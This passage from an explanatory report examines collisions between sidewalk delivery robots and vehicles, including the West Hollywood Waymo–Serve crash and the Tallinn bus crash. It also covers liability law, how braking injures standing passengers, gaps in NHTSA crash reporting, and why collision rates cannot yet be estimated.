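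These safeguards can all stop a robot, but they cannot move it out of a lane. The robot's software may have stopped it the first time after detecting the turning car, and then either the supervisor or the software may have judged the way clear. Neither company has said who or what restarted the robot. Once it had rolled into the car's path, a second stop would only have left it there.

Video delay could have contributed, although this is inference because the delay on the robot's link that evening is not public. If the supervisor's picture was half a second old, a car turning at 10 mph would have been more than 2 metres nearer than it appeared. If the supervisor then took perhaps a second to react, the car would have covered nearly 7 metres in total, and further still while the command travelled back to the robot. Serve wrote in the same annual report that networks used for remote supervision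 "frequently fail, slow down or get interrupted". It added that relying too much on people and networks made supervision an inadequate safeguard.

A narrow camera view is a less likely cause. The lane positions imply that the car came from ahead of the robot and to its right, so a forward camera would probably have shown it throughout the turn. A supervisor could still have missed it while concentrating on the kerb ramp, or because the robot had turned to line up with the ramp. Headlights at night can also make a car's speed hard to judge. A supervisor who did see the car might have taken its low speed as an offer to wait, as it might be from a human driver. In that case, the supervisor would have expected the car to wait while the car's software predicted that the robot would stay still, with no direct communication between them to correct the mistake.

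### How Serve's crossings have changed

Serve Robotics had just over 100 robots at the end of 2024 and over 2,000 a year later. Its *Form 10-K* for 2025 still lists crossings among the places where supervisors can assist, but does not promise that a person watches every crossing. It describes supervisors as available for "specific, predefined situations" and each robot as designed to operate safely and independently. One supervisor may oversee several deliveries at once.

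Serve's staffing also suggests that it depends more on the robots' autonomy than it did in 2024. The company had 121 employees at the end of 2024, about 45 percent of them in operations, and 380 a year later, about 49 percent in operations. The number of robots per operations worker therefore rose from about two to about eleven. This ratio is only a rough guide, because many of those workers repair or move robots and do not supervise them, and a large part of the fleet is idle on most days.

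A Serve co-founder told Fortune (2025) that engineers spend significant time working out whether a robot is "safe enough to cross the street", considering factors such as the pedestrian signal and the condition of the ground.

Serve says its third-generation robot has a top speed of 11 mph, roughly twice that of the previous generation, and stops 40 percent more quickly. A faster robot spends less time in the road, so the signal is less likely to change while it is crossing, but it also gives a turning car less warning. If a robot stopped 2 metres from a car's path and then set off again at 2 m/s², with no speed limit at the start, it would reach the path in 1.4 seconds, compared with about two seconds in the example above.

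### What California law said

In 2024, California had no statewide law written for sidewalk robots and largely left cities to permit or restrict them. The state's Vehicle Code therefore had to cover the robots, although it was drafted without them in mind.

Section 467 defines a pedestrian as a person on foot or using certain devices, such as a wheelchair. A delivery robot is not a person, so section 21950, which makes drivers yield to pedestrians in crosswalks, does not clearly protect it. Section 21451 may protect it, because it requires a driver turning on a green light to yield to "other traffic" as well as to pedestrians lawfully in the crosswalk. The code's definition of traffic includes vehicles and other conveyances, and it defines a vehicle as a device that can move people or property on a highway. Read literally, that definition covers a delivery robot.

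Calling the robot a vehicle also raises a problem, because the code generally bars motor vehicles from driving on sidewalks. Serve says US law allows delivery robots on most sidewalks by default.

If a court treated the robot like a pedestrian, it would matter a great deal what the signal showed when the robot started crossing. Section 21456 forbids pedestrians to start crossing against a steady hand, but tells those already partway across to continue to the sidewalk. The robot would have broken that rule if it entered late, but if it entered in time, it would have been right to finish crossing, although section 21950 also requires pedestrians to take care for their own safety.

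### Who could have prevented it

Either side could have avoided the collision by waiting a few seconds. The robot needed four or five seconds to get from the left lane to the kerb, and the car needed about three to complete its turn and clear the crosswalk. The car was better placed to wait because it had more sensors, had a clear view of an object that had just been moving along a crosswalk, and was not standing in a traffic lane. Earlier, Serve had the better chance to prevent the collision, because the robot could have stayed at the kerb.

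California courts can divide the blame under the rule of comparative negligence, which the state's supreme court adopted in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* in 1975. Each party's compensation falls by its own share of the fault. If a court put 60 percent of the blame on Serve, Waymo could recover 60 percent of its repair costs and Serve 40 percent of its own. Serve's share would probably be the larger if the robot had left the kerb against the red hand, and Waymo's would grow if the robot had entered lawfully. Under the safe-distance model that Mobileye's researchers proposed, the question would instead be how far away the car was when the robot moved off again. Neither company has made that distance public.

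No lawsuit between the two companies has come to light, and the damage was probably too small to justify one. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Waymo robo-taxi and sidewalk delivery robot collide in Los Angeles* noted the questions about liability and procedure but did not settle them. Lawsuits by people whom robots have hit may answer some of these questions sooner. Cortright's *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (2026) reports that a woman in Arizona is suing a food delivery robot company, claiming that its robot struck and injured her repeatedly, and that a New Jersey man plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company over a robot that he says hit him on his bicycle. Such cases could establish how much care a robot's operator owes to other road users, but they would not decide how much care a car's operator must take around a robot.

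Waymo's public response was about what happens after a crash. The car alerts Fleet Response, whose remote staff advise it, and Rider Support, which can call the emergency services. This procedure suits a crash with injured people, but it doesn't warn Serve that a Waymo car is about to turn across one of its robots.

News outlets do not appear to have reported another collision between a robotaxi and a delivery robot as of early December 2026, although both fleets have grown several times over and now share more cities. That is mildly encouraging, but small collisions could easily go unnoticed. The West Hollywood crash became news because someone filmed it, and a collision that only scuffs a bumper and dents a robot might not meet the reporting thresholds that the federal order has had since June 2025.

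## The 2026 Tallinn crash that injured bus passengers

On 26 October 2026, a Starship delivery robot entered a crosswalk in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. A city bus with a human driver braked sharply and hit it. The braking threw standing passengers to the floor, injuring up to nine. Driverless vehicles face the same trade-off when a small machine rolls into the road, because braking hard may protect the machine but hurt people.

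### What happened

The collision happened at about 6 pm on a Monday at the corner of Luise and Tehnika streets, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the public broadcaster ERR. Tallinn Transport, the city's bus company, said that the robot came from Tehnika Street and that the bus driver and other road users saw it approaching. The delivery robot was named after Bolt, the Estonian ride-hailing and delivery company, but Starship developed and operated it.

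Kaper (2026) reports in *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* that a camera on the bus filmed the impact and the robot being pushed across the road. The Slovenian article *Trčila avtobus in dostavni robot* reports that the impact threw the robot across the road, after which it picked itself up and drove away. The robot probably stayed upright, since a box on wheels could hardly right itself after overturning.

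Tallinn Transport said "up to nine" people were injured, which *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) changed to "at least nine". *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in the Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, classes the injuries as minor. The day after the crash, Tallinn Transport board member Andrei Novikov said the police must establish what had happened. The police do not appear to have published a finding as of early December 2026, so most of what is known comes from the two companies involved.

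Robots and buses had collided in Tallinn before. In April 2020, a robot struck the right wheel of a bus that was turning in the Mustamäe district. Nobody was hurt, possibly because the bus was turning slowly.

### How a robot can misread a red light

Starship did not dispute that its robot crossed on red. According to The Machine Record, the company blamed night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. Starship's software is private, but camera-based signal readers generally work in four steps:

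1. The software uses its map and position to estimate where the signal should appear in the camera image.
2. It looks for lit shapes in that part of the image.
3. It sorts each shape by colour and outline, such as a red standing figure or a green walking one.
4. It decides which lamp controls its own crossing and checks that the answer holds over several images.

Seen from across a 14-metre road, a pedestrian lamp 20 cm wide fills less than one degree of the camera's view. That is about 17 pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 90 degrees. If the robot's estimate of its heading is off by a degree or two, it may search the part of the image beside the lamp.

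Darkness makes the third step harder. A camera set for a dim street can overexpose a bright lamp, so that the centres of red and green lights both look nearly white. The lamp's housing also disappears into the dark, so the lamp's position within it can't be used to tell red from green. An illuminated advertisement can then add a bright patch of the wrong colour to the search area.

The alignment of the signals affects the fourth step. As in West Hollywood, cars may have a green light while pedestrians crossing alongside them have a red one. If the two lamps appear close together from the robot's position, the software can read the cars' light correctly but take it for the pedestrian signal. A sidewalk robot's cameras are less than 60 cm from the ground, so it sees the lamps from an angle that the engineers who placed them probably never considered.

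The crash happened on a Monday, the day after the clocks went back. At 6 pm the sun had been down for more than an hour, whereas at 6 pm on the previous Friday it had only just set. This may have been the first working day that autumn when robots operated at this junction in full darkness during the evening rush. But Starship's robots had worked through many Estonian winters, so darkness alone cannot have caused the mistake.

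Pepe Aaviksoo, Starship's head of operations, said that "exceptional situations do occur" (quoted in Wilkins). Engineers call such situations edge cases. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, compares delivery robots to self-driving cars that encounter situations their developers and simulators have not yet modelled. The article followed two robot crashes into Chicago bus shelters, where clean glass is hard for sensors to detect. But clean glass and lit advertisements near traffic lights are both common in cities, so robots will keep encountering them.

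The size of the fleet also makes rare errors frequent. If all of Starship's 125,000 daily crossings had signals and the software misread one in a million, a robot would cross on red about every eight days. Most of those errors would do no harm, because no vehicle would be near.

The robot also had sensors for detecting vehicles, so a misread signal does not fully explain the crash. The robot may have detected the bus but predicted that the bus would stop. A robot that reads its own light as green also infers that cross traffic has a red one, and a bus 30 metres away at 30 km/h may look much the same whether or not its driver is about to brake. The robot could guard against this by waiting until approaching vehicles have visibly slowed, but it would then miss some green lights.

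Starship could also have its software treat any doubtful signal as red, since an unnecessary stop delays the robot by a minute, while crossing on red can cause a crash. If signals broadcast their state by radio, robots would not need to read the lamps. Starship immediately routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated. That protects one crossing, but other junctions may have the same mix of lights.

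The bus driver also had to anticipate the robot's movements. Starship's robots normally wait at the kerb, so a driver who sees one approaching a red light has good reason to expect it to stop. Maasikamäe's *How to Share Sidewalks with Autonomous Robots?* (2024), a master's thesis written in Tallinn, is about robots on pavements, but drivers also need to predict what a robot will do, and from further away than pedestrians do. If the bus was in the lane nearest the robot, about a metre from the kerb, the driver had only 0.6 seconds between the robot leaving the kerb and reaching the bus's path.

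### Whether the robot left the scene

Loštšin reports in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (ERR, 2026) that the robot left before the police arrived. Tallinn Transport said that leaving without meeting the legal duties of someone involved in a traffic accident may be an offence.

Starship disagreed, saying its telemetry, the data a robot sends back as it travels, showed the robot had moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes.

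Both accounts could be true. The robot may have cleared the road, waited several minutes and driven off before a police car got through rush-hour traffic. Moving out of the lane was sensible, since a stationary robot in the dark could have caused a second crash. Leaving the junction is harder to defend, although the robot probably could not detect that people had fallen inside the bus. Starship staff would have learned of this only by looking at the camera images or answering a call from the scene. Starship had said in April 2026 that its robots work without active human supervision, so nobody there may have been watching.

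The telemetry should show when the robot left, and perhaps whether a remote supervisor told it to go. Starship holds that data, so the police would need to obtain it from the company.

### Responsibility under Estonian law

Estonia has had rules for delivery robots since 14 July 2017, when an amendment to its Traffic Act took effect. The amendment, parliament's *Liiklusseaduse muutmise seadus* (2017), calls such a machine a *robotliikur* and defines it partly by its wheels or other running gear. It also inserts the robot directly after the pedestrian in two of the act's existing definitions, which suggests that lawmakers saw it mainly as pavement traffic.

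The robot must carry a legible identification number and its user's name and telephone number, according to *Eesti idufirma Starship Technologies pakirobot lubati liiklusesse*, by the law firm NJORD Law. The user must be an Estonian resident aged 18 or over, have the necessary skills and be sober. The firm concludes that whoever holds the robot is responsible just as an ordinary driver is, because after an accident the police also have to establish whether the driver was sober.

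These rules fit a person who accompanies or steers one robot, but they are awkward to apply to a company with thousands. If software decided to cross and nobody was steering, it is unclear whose sobriety the police should check, and checking would explain little about the crash. The phone number is more useful, because a bus driver can ring it while the robot is still there. Because of the Bolt branding, a court would also have to decide whether Bolt or Starship was the user.

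The driver was easier to identify in another Tallinn crash three months earlier. On 23 July 2026, a person was driving a taxi over a data link for the company Bliq when it collided with another car at a junction. Estonian law treated the remote operator as the driver, according to bne IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* (2026). Legal experts thought the existing law was flexible enough for remotely driven vehicles but expected gaps to appear as they became more common. Fully autonomous cars were still banned from the roads.

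Unlike the taxi, the robot may not have had an identifiable person making its decisions, so the strongest case against Starship would probably concern how the company had tested its signal reader in the dark, why it had approved this crossing and how many robots each supervisor had to cover.

Compensation may be easier to settle than blame. After a car drove out in front of a self-driving bus in Tallinn's Ülemiste City district, Postimees' *Law not ready for autonomous vehicle accidents* reported that compulsory motor insurance applied whether or not a vehicle had a driver. The injured passengers could therefore probably claim on the bus's insurance first, and the insurer could then try to recover the money from Starship.

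### How braking hurts people

The danger to the bus passengers came from the braking. The impact with the robot can hardly have hurt anyone on board, because a city bus with passengers weighs perhaps 15 tonnes and a Starship robot about 38 kg. If the bus hit the robot at 30 km/h, the collision would have slowed the bus by less than 0.1 km/h.

A standing person topples when deceleration exceeds roughly g × d ÷ h, where d is the horizontal distance from the body's centre of mass to the front edge of the feet and h is the height of the centre of mass. If d is 15 cm and h is 1 metre, the threshold is about 1.5 m/s². People can withstand more by stepping forward or holding a rail, but 3 m/s², which counts as gentle braking for a car, is twice this threshold.

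The table gives stopping distances for an automated bus that starts to brake after half a second. A human driver would need more room.

| Braking | Likely effect on standing passengers | Stopping distance from 30 km/h | From 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s² | Most keep their balance | 27 m | 71 m |
| 3 m/s² | Many without a handhold stumble or fall | 16 m | 39 m |
| 6 m/s² | Even people holding on may fall | 10 m | 23 m |

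A passenger who loses all grip keeps moving forward while the bus slows. If the bus brakes at 6 m/s², a passenger who slides 2 metres along the aisle hits whatever is there at about 18 km/h. Friction with the floor would reduce this speed.

A light, slow robot can therefore cause serious harm without hitting anyone, because the energy comes from the larger vehicle when its driver reacts suddenly to the robot. Counting only the people whom robots strike would miss these injuries.

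Most robotaxi riders are seated and wearing seat belts, which makes them much safer. Their greater risk is being hit from behind. In Denver, another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo car that was yielding to a pedestrian. The Waymo was right to yield, but it could not control how closely the other vehicle was following.

An automated bus in Gothenburg, Sweden, had a similar crash on 25 May 2026. The bus, made by the Turkish company Karsan, had been carrying paying passengers for an hour when it braked and a tram hit it from behind, according to Reuters' *Turkey's Karsan self-driving bus hit in Sweden on first day of service* (2026). Nobody reported an injury, but the crash damaged property and disrupted services, according to OECD's *Self-Driving Bus Collides with Tram on First Passenger Day in Gothenburg* (2026). Steel wheels grip rails less well than tyres grip a road, so a tram needs more room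 to stop than a bus does, and braking hard in front of a tram is riskier than braking hard in front of a car.

### Should a car brake as hard for a machine as for a person?

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 mph when a robot appears 25 metres ahead. If the car starts braking half a second later, it can stop in time by braking hard, at 7 m/s², but with gentle braking, at 3 m/s², it would hit the robot at about 19 mph.

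Suppose a human driver is following one second behind, takes 1.5 seconds to react, and then also brakes at 7 m/s². If the automated car brakes hard, it avoids the robot, but the driver behind hits the automated car at about 22 mph, wrecking two cars with people in them. If the cars weigh the same, each changes speed by about 11 mph, a little above the range in which few occupants suffer more than minor injuries. If the automated car brakes gently, it destroys the robot, but the driver behind can stop by braking at about 4 m/s².

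On these figures, gentle braking is better if the object is certainly a delivery robot, but it may be hard to be certain. A wheelchair user moves on wheels at about the same speed as a sidewalk robot, and a crouching child can be about the same height. Children also play around the robots, so someone may be beside or behind a robot even when it is correctly identified.

A rough calculation shows how likely an object must be to be a robot, not a person, before the software should avoid braking hard. Suppose that one hard stop in five leads to a rear-end crash, and that one such crash in ten seriously hurts someone. Each hard stop then causes 0.02 serious injuries on average. Suppose also that a car hitting a pedestrian at 19 mph causes a serious injury one time in six. Braking hard is then better if the chance that the object is a person exceeds about 12 percent. Counting deaths lowers that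 threshold, because around 5 percent of pedestrians hit at that speed die, while rear-end crashes at such speeds rarely kill anyone. If one death counts as much as ten serious injuries, the threshold falls to about 3 percent. Under these assumptions, which are guesses, the software should still brake hard if it estimates a 95 percent chance that the object is a robot. At 99.9 percent, it could reasonably avoid braking hard if a car is close behind.

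It is difficult to be 99.9 percent sure that an object is a robot when it is dark and there is less than a second to decide. Developers would also have to show that 999 in 1,000 objects the software rates at 99.9 percent really are robots, and the exceptions are the children and wheelchair users the rule must protect.

Hitting the robot can endanger bystanders too. A 38 kg robot knocked forward at 19 mph has about 1,300 joules of kinetic energy, around 25 times as much as at walking pace, and could hit anyone waiting at the kerb. The robot could also get dragged under a bus or van and damage the vehicle's steering or brakes.

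Drivers' duty to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front is another argument for braking hard, but a weak one. The duty is a good reason to blame the driver behind after a rear-end crash. The automated car should still take into account a crash it can predict, because its passengers will be hurt just as badly whoever is at fault.

An automated car has an advantage over the Tallinn bus driver, who had to act almost at once and could not easily check the traffic behind. The car's sensors cover all directions, so it can measure the gap to the following vehicle and adjust its braking to match. It can also brake gently at first, then harder if uncertainty about the object ahead remains. At 30 mph, braking at 3 m/s² for the first half-second and 7 m/s² after that adds about 3.6 metres to the stopping distance, compared with braking at 7 m/s² from the start. If that extra distance would make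 the car hit an object that might be a person, the car should brake hard immediately.

For an automated bus with standing passengers, the better precaution is to slow down before the crossing. Without throwing most of its passengers off balance, it could stop in 27 metres from 30 km/h but would need 71 metres from 50 km/h. The Tallinn driver had a green light and saw the robot approaching. An automated bus could slow down when a robot is moving near the kerb, even on a green light, and lose a few seconds if the robot stops as expected.

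## What crash reports and near-miss studies can show

The collisions in West Hollywood and Tallinn show how an encounter between a vehicle and a delivery robot can go wrong, but not how often this happens. Calculating a collision rate requires counts of both collisions and encounters. U.S. federal rules provide part of the collision count by making driverless-car companies report crashes, but no rule provides a count of encounters.

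### What driverless-car companies must report

NHTSA introduced the Standing General Order in 2021 and has amended it three times. It applies only to the companies it names, including Waymo. They must report a crash if the automated driving system was running during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and lasts until April 2028. It defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. A company that fails to report risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

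The company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, a vehicle needs towing, or any vehicle involved hits a "vulnerable road user", a term that covers only people. It must report other crashes by the middle of the following month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, it must report a crash only if its car was the sole vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object.

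The table applies this wording to a robot.

| What happens | Must the company report it? |
|---|---|
| The car bumps a robot at 4 mph, and nobody finds or alleges any damage | No |
| The car bumps a robot at 4 mph and does $300 of damage | Yes, monthly |
| A robot rolls into the side of the car and does $300 of damage | Unclear |
| A robot rolls into the side of the car and does $1,500 of damage | Yes, monthly |
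| The car stops for a robot, and a van hits the car from behind and does $300 of damage | No |
| The same, but the van's driver goes to hospital | Yes, within five days |
| An automated bus stops just short of a robot, and standing passengers fall and go to hospital | No |

Waymo would therefore still have to report the West Hollywood collision, since its car struck the robot and both were damaged. Even a scuffed bumper would be enough to require a report. The rule is less clear when a sidewalk robot strikes a car, because the order defines "motor vehicle" but not "vehicle". If the robot is a vehicle, two vehicles were involved and the car was the one struck, so the company would not have to report $300 of damage. If the robot is an object, the car was the only vehicle involved, and the company must report the same damage.

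The bus case shows the most serious gap. In Tallinn the bus hit the robot, so an equivalent crash involving an automated bus in the United States would count under the order. If the driver had stopped a metre earlier, just as many passengers might have fallen, but the incident would not have counted as a crash because there was no impact.

The 2025 reporting thresholds exclude mostly minor crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed the reports that companies filed for July 2021 to December 2024 in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. After removing duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes on public roads, they had 736 crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22 percent of these to the police. The automated car was stopped in 429 of the 736 crashes. Many of those were light knocks from other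 vehicles, which companies no longer have to report. Excluding them makes the data easier to use, but it also removes minor rear-end collisions that happen when a robotaxi stops for a delivery robot.

### How a report records a robot

The federal form has a field called "Crash With". NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the data before the June 2025 changes, lists several kinds of vehicle, pedestrians, cyclists, other non-motorists, poles and trees, other fixed objects, and animals as choices, but not robots. Platform Aeronaut's copy of the filing for the West Hollywood collision shows that Waymo chose "Other, see Narrative". That option was still in use in December 2025, when Waymo chose it in another crash report.

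Counting robot collisions therefore requires searching the written descriptions, and a search can miss cases or include the wrong ones. Platform Aeronaut reports that a Waymo car in Los Angeles hit a "remote controlled robot" at 11 mph in March 2025, and that the robot was a toy. A search for "robot" would count that crash, but would miss a report that used the legal term "personal delivery device" or one whose description the company had withheld. Companies may claim that a description is confidential business information, and Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all descriptions had something redacted and a few were blank.

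Official summaries do not separate out robots either. Espeland's (2026) NHTSA slides, *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, sort 1,437 crashes of light automated vehicles up to June 2025 by type. In 144 of them, the vehicle hit something in front of it and no other moving vehicle was involved. The slides divide these into pedestrians and animals, parked vehicles, and "stationary object / other", which accounts for 111. If the West Hollywood robot is among the 144, it is probably in that last category, along with debris, hanging chains and gate arms.

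### What robot operators must report

The companies that run most sidewalk robots have no federal duty to report crashes. As of April 2025, the order's list of companies does not include Starship, Serve, Coco or DoorDash. It does include Avride, which runs both cars and robots, and a few makers of road-going delivery vehicles, such as Nuro. But the order applies to motor vehicles, which it defines as machines made primarily for use on public roads. Sidewalk robots are made primarily for sidewalks, so even Avride probably does not have to report its robots' crashes.

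If a driverless car broke the glass of an empty bus shelter, its company would have to report the crash to NHTSA, however cheap the glass, because the car was the only vehicle involved. Two delivery robots broke bus shelters in Chicago in March 2026, but neither company had to report it.

### Chicago's pilot and complaints in Los Angeles

Cities can fill some of the gap through permits. Chicago's council approved a trial of delivery robots in 2022. Each operator needs an Emerging Business Permit from the city's licensing department, which manages the trial with the transport department, according to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*. Coco started in late 2024, and Serve started with 50 robots in September 2025. By spring 2026 the two had about 100 robots in the city. The trial will end in May 2027 unless the council renews it.

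Chicago has two official sources of information about what the robots do, their operators and the public. The operators' permits require them to report injuries, according to CBS News, and two city offices review monthly reports from Coco and Serve, according to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026). The public can file reports through 311, the city's line for non-emergency requests, which added a category for delivery robots in December 2025.

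Josh Robertson, a resident, collects a third set of reports. He started a petition to pause the trial until the city releases its findings on safety and disability access, holds a public hearing and sets clear rules. By 8 December 2025 it had more than 2,350 signatures and over 350 incident reports, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). A later article reposted by longform.social puts the number of reports at about 850. The reports include collisions with people, pets and cyclists as well as blocked pavements, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions*.

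The 850 reports do not give a rate of harm, although they would come to more than eight for each of the city's roughly 100 robots. The form is attached to a petition against the robots, so people who dislike them are more likely to fill it in. Several people may report the same event, and a blocked pavement counts the same as a broken bone. But many people who had to step around a robot will never have heard of the petition. The reports are therefore better evidence of the kinds of trouble that occur than of how much there is. According to Government Technology, one resident says he tripped over a Serve robot and needed stitches, an injury that a federal order about car crashes would not cover.

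The two bus-shelter crashes came to light through video. On 22 March 2026, a Serve robot drove through a glass panel in the West Town district. Two days later, a Coco robot did the same in Lincoln Park. Nobody was hurt. GRASP Lab reports that the companies gave different explanations. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three sensors had failed at once and that the glass was hard to see in the robot's video. Coco said that dull light had hidden the glass from its robot's sensors and that a remote operator had also decided to steer around a post and through the shelter.

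Kashani compared Serve's safeguards to layers of Swiss cheese, where one layer covers the holes in another. The comparison works if the layers fail independently. If each of three sensors missed one obstacle in 1,000 for unrelated reasons, all three would miss the same obstacle once in a billion. But cameras and laser sensors can both miss clean glass, so the actual figure may be much closer to one in 1,000. Serve has since made its robots slow down near bus shelters. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania are working on an ultrasonic sensor, which would fail for different reasons because sound does not pass through glass.

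Los Angeles has far more robots and robotaxis than Chicago has robots. The city's transport department, LADOT, has had permit rules for delivery robots since 2021. Its *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules & Guidelines* (2021) is detailed enough to distinguish a robot "dwelling" in one place, for up to an hour, from one that is parked. As in Chicago, the public mostly learns of incidents from individual cases. In September 2025 a video from neighbouring West Hollywood showed a Serve robot and a man on a mobility scooter colliding on the pavement. Popular Science describes other videos of robots getting lost, bumping into things and struggling to cross streets. These videos show that such events happen, but not how often, because people tend to film and post the strange or embarrassing ones.

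### Measuring near misses

Collisions are rare, so traffic researchers also study near misses, which happen more often. One common measure is post-encroachment time, the number of seconds between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there, which is zero in a collision. Suppose a robot crosses ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph and clears the car's path when the car is 20 metres away. The car reaches that spot 1.5 seconds later, which is the post-encroachment time.

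A 1.5-second gap between a car and a delivery robot can be much safer when the car goes first. The robot is then 2.5 metres from the car's path when the car clears it, and a robot at walking pace can easily stop in that distance. If the robot goes first and stalls just before clearing the path, the car, 20 metres away, needs hard braking and all of that distance to avoid it. A study that reports only the gap in seconds, without saying who went first and how fast they were going, combines these two situations.

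Post-encroachment time also misses some emergencies. If a car brakes hard, stops a metre short of the robot and waits four seconds for it to move away, the post-encroachment time is more than four seconds, which looks safe. Time to collision would reveal the danger, because it was 1.5 seconds when the car was 20 metres away with the robot in its path. A good near-miss study would record both measures and the car's braking.

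Research on robots has so far concentrated on pavements. Gehrke and colleagues' *Observed sidewalk autonomous delivery robot interactions with pedestrians and bicyclists* (2023) is a campus study. *Using Unsupervised Learning to Explore Robot-Pedestrian Interactions in Urban Environments* (2024) looked for patterns in recorded encounters between a robot and pedestrians, using a method that doesn't need labelled data. People supervised the robot's trips, so its behaviour may differ from that of a robot working alone. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) observed delivery robots in a central business district and recorded abrupt stops and near-collisions, often with pedestrians who were looking down at their phones.

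That fieldwork also found that some shop owners stop accepting robot deliveries at the busiest times. Because this keeps some robots off the streets when they would meet the most people, a near-miss rate from such a district would underestimate the rate for a robot that worked through the rush.

None of this research measures how cars respond to delivery robots. For human drivers, a researcher could measure this cheaply by alternately sending a robot and a pedestrian to the same crosswalk and recording whether the next driver stopped. If drivers stopped for 60 percent of pedestrians and 50 percent of robots, the trial would need nearly 400 crossings of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The results would not apply to robotaxis, because each company's software responds to robots in its own way. Each robotaxi company would need to run the same trial with its own cars.

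Simulation can test robotaxis without putting anyone at risk. A developer can have a virtual robot stop halfway across a street, reverse or emerge from behind a van thousands of times, at slightly different distances. But the result depends on how the virtual robot behaves. If it never starts moving again after stopping in a crosswalk, the simulation won't reproduce the West Hollywood collision.

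### Why nobody can state a collision rate

News reports describe one collision between a robotaxi and a delivery robot. Calculating a collision rate would require knowing how often they have encountered each other. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Robot companies choose when to publish totals, and Starship's count of daily crossings includes every road crossing, whether or not a car is nearby.

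An estimate is possible, but it depends on guesses. The table gives a low and a high guess for Los Angeles, both meant to be plausible. Starship's figures work out to about 40 crossings per robot per day, between the two guesses in the second row.

| | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Robots at work each day | 200 | 1,000 |
| Road crossings per robot per day | 20 | 60 |
| Robotaxis passing each crossing point per hour | 0.5 | 6 |
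| Seconds around a crossing within which a passing robotaxi counts as a meeting | 10 | 20 |
| Meetings per year | About 2,000 | About 730,000 |

On the low guess, robots make 4,000 crossings a day, and a robotaxi comes by during one crossing in 720. On the high guess, they make 60,000, and a robotaxi comes by during one in 30. One collision a year would mean a rate of 1 in 2,000 meetings on the low guess and 1 in 730,000 on the high guess. A car company would treat the first rate as an emergency and the second as a modest problem. The last row of guesses depends on a definition, and it alone changes the answer by a factor of two.

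With so few collisions, even a perfect count of meetings would leave the collision rate very uncertain. If the chance of a collision is p per meeting, the chance of seeing none in n meetings is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) and falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. So after n meetings without a collision, one can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With one collision, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 4.7/n.

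| Meetings | After no collisions, the rate is probably below | After one collision, the rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 210 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 210,000 |

One collision also sets a lower limit on the rate, but a very loose one. A single collision in 100,000 meetings would fit a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 2 million. Being confident that the rate was below one in a million would take 3 million meetings without a collision. Los Angeles would produce that many meetings in about four years on the high guess and about 1,500 years on the low guess.

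Teoh and colleagues had the same difficulty with pedestrians, although they knew Waymo's mileage. In about 50 million driverless miles, they found one collision with a pedestrian serious enough to report to the police, about a quarter of the human drivers' rate. But with a single case, the uncertainty ranged from 97 percent below the human rate to 69 percent above it. For crashes of all kinds, they had 64 cases and could say with some confidence that Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower.

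### What would settle the argument over safety

Operators say their robots are safe and make streets safer. Coco says its robots had completed more than a million miles of deliveries and that the Lincoln Park crash was the first of its kind. Kashani says Serve has an "awesome safety record" and argues that each robot trip means one less car trip. Critics point to witnessed incidents. Robertson said he was thankful nobody had been standing behind the glass. McClure (2026), in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, complains that robots too often fail to understand the rules of the road or the pavement.

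Coco's one event in a million miles is too little data to show that robots crash less often than human drivers. By the arithmetic above, it is consistent with a true rate of up to 4.7 per million miles. Human drivers in the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied were involved in 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. The two rates also measure different things, since most crashes between cars are worse than a broken pane of glass. Coco's figure counts only events "of its kind", so it excludes every other sort of incident, including the collisions with people that Robertson's form records.

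Kashani's argument about replacing cars is stronger, and it can be tested. Starship's robots have travelled 22 million kilometres, or about 13.7 million miles. The human drivers in the same study were involved in 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, so cars covering Starship's distance would have been in about 20. If the robots have been involved in fewer than 20 injury crashes, and if every delivery replaced a car trip of the same length, they have probably made the streets safer. Both conditions are uncertain. Starship has not published a count of injuries, and a full count would have to include the passengers on the Tallinn bus. Some deliveries would otherwise have gone by bicycle, as they do with the Chicago courier firm Cut Cats, and replacing a cyclist removes much less danger than replacing a car.

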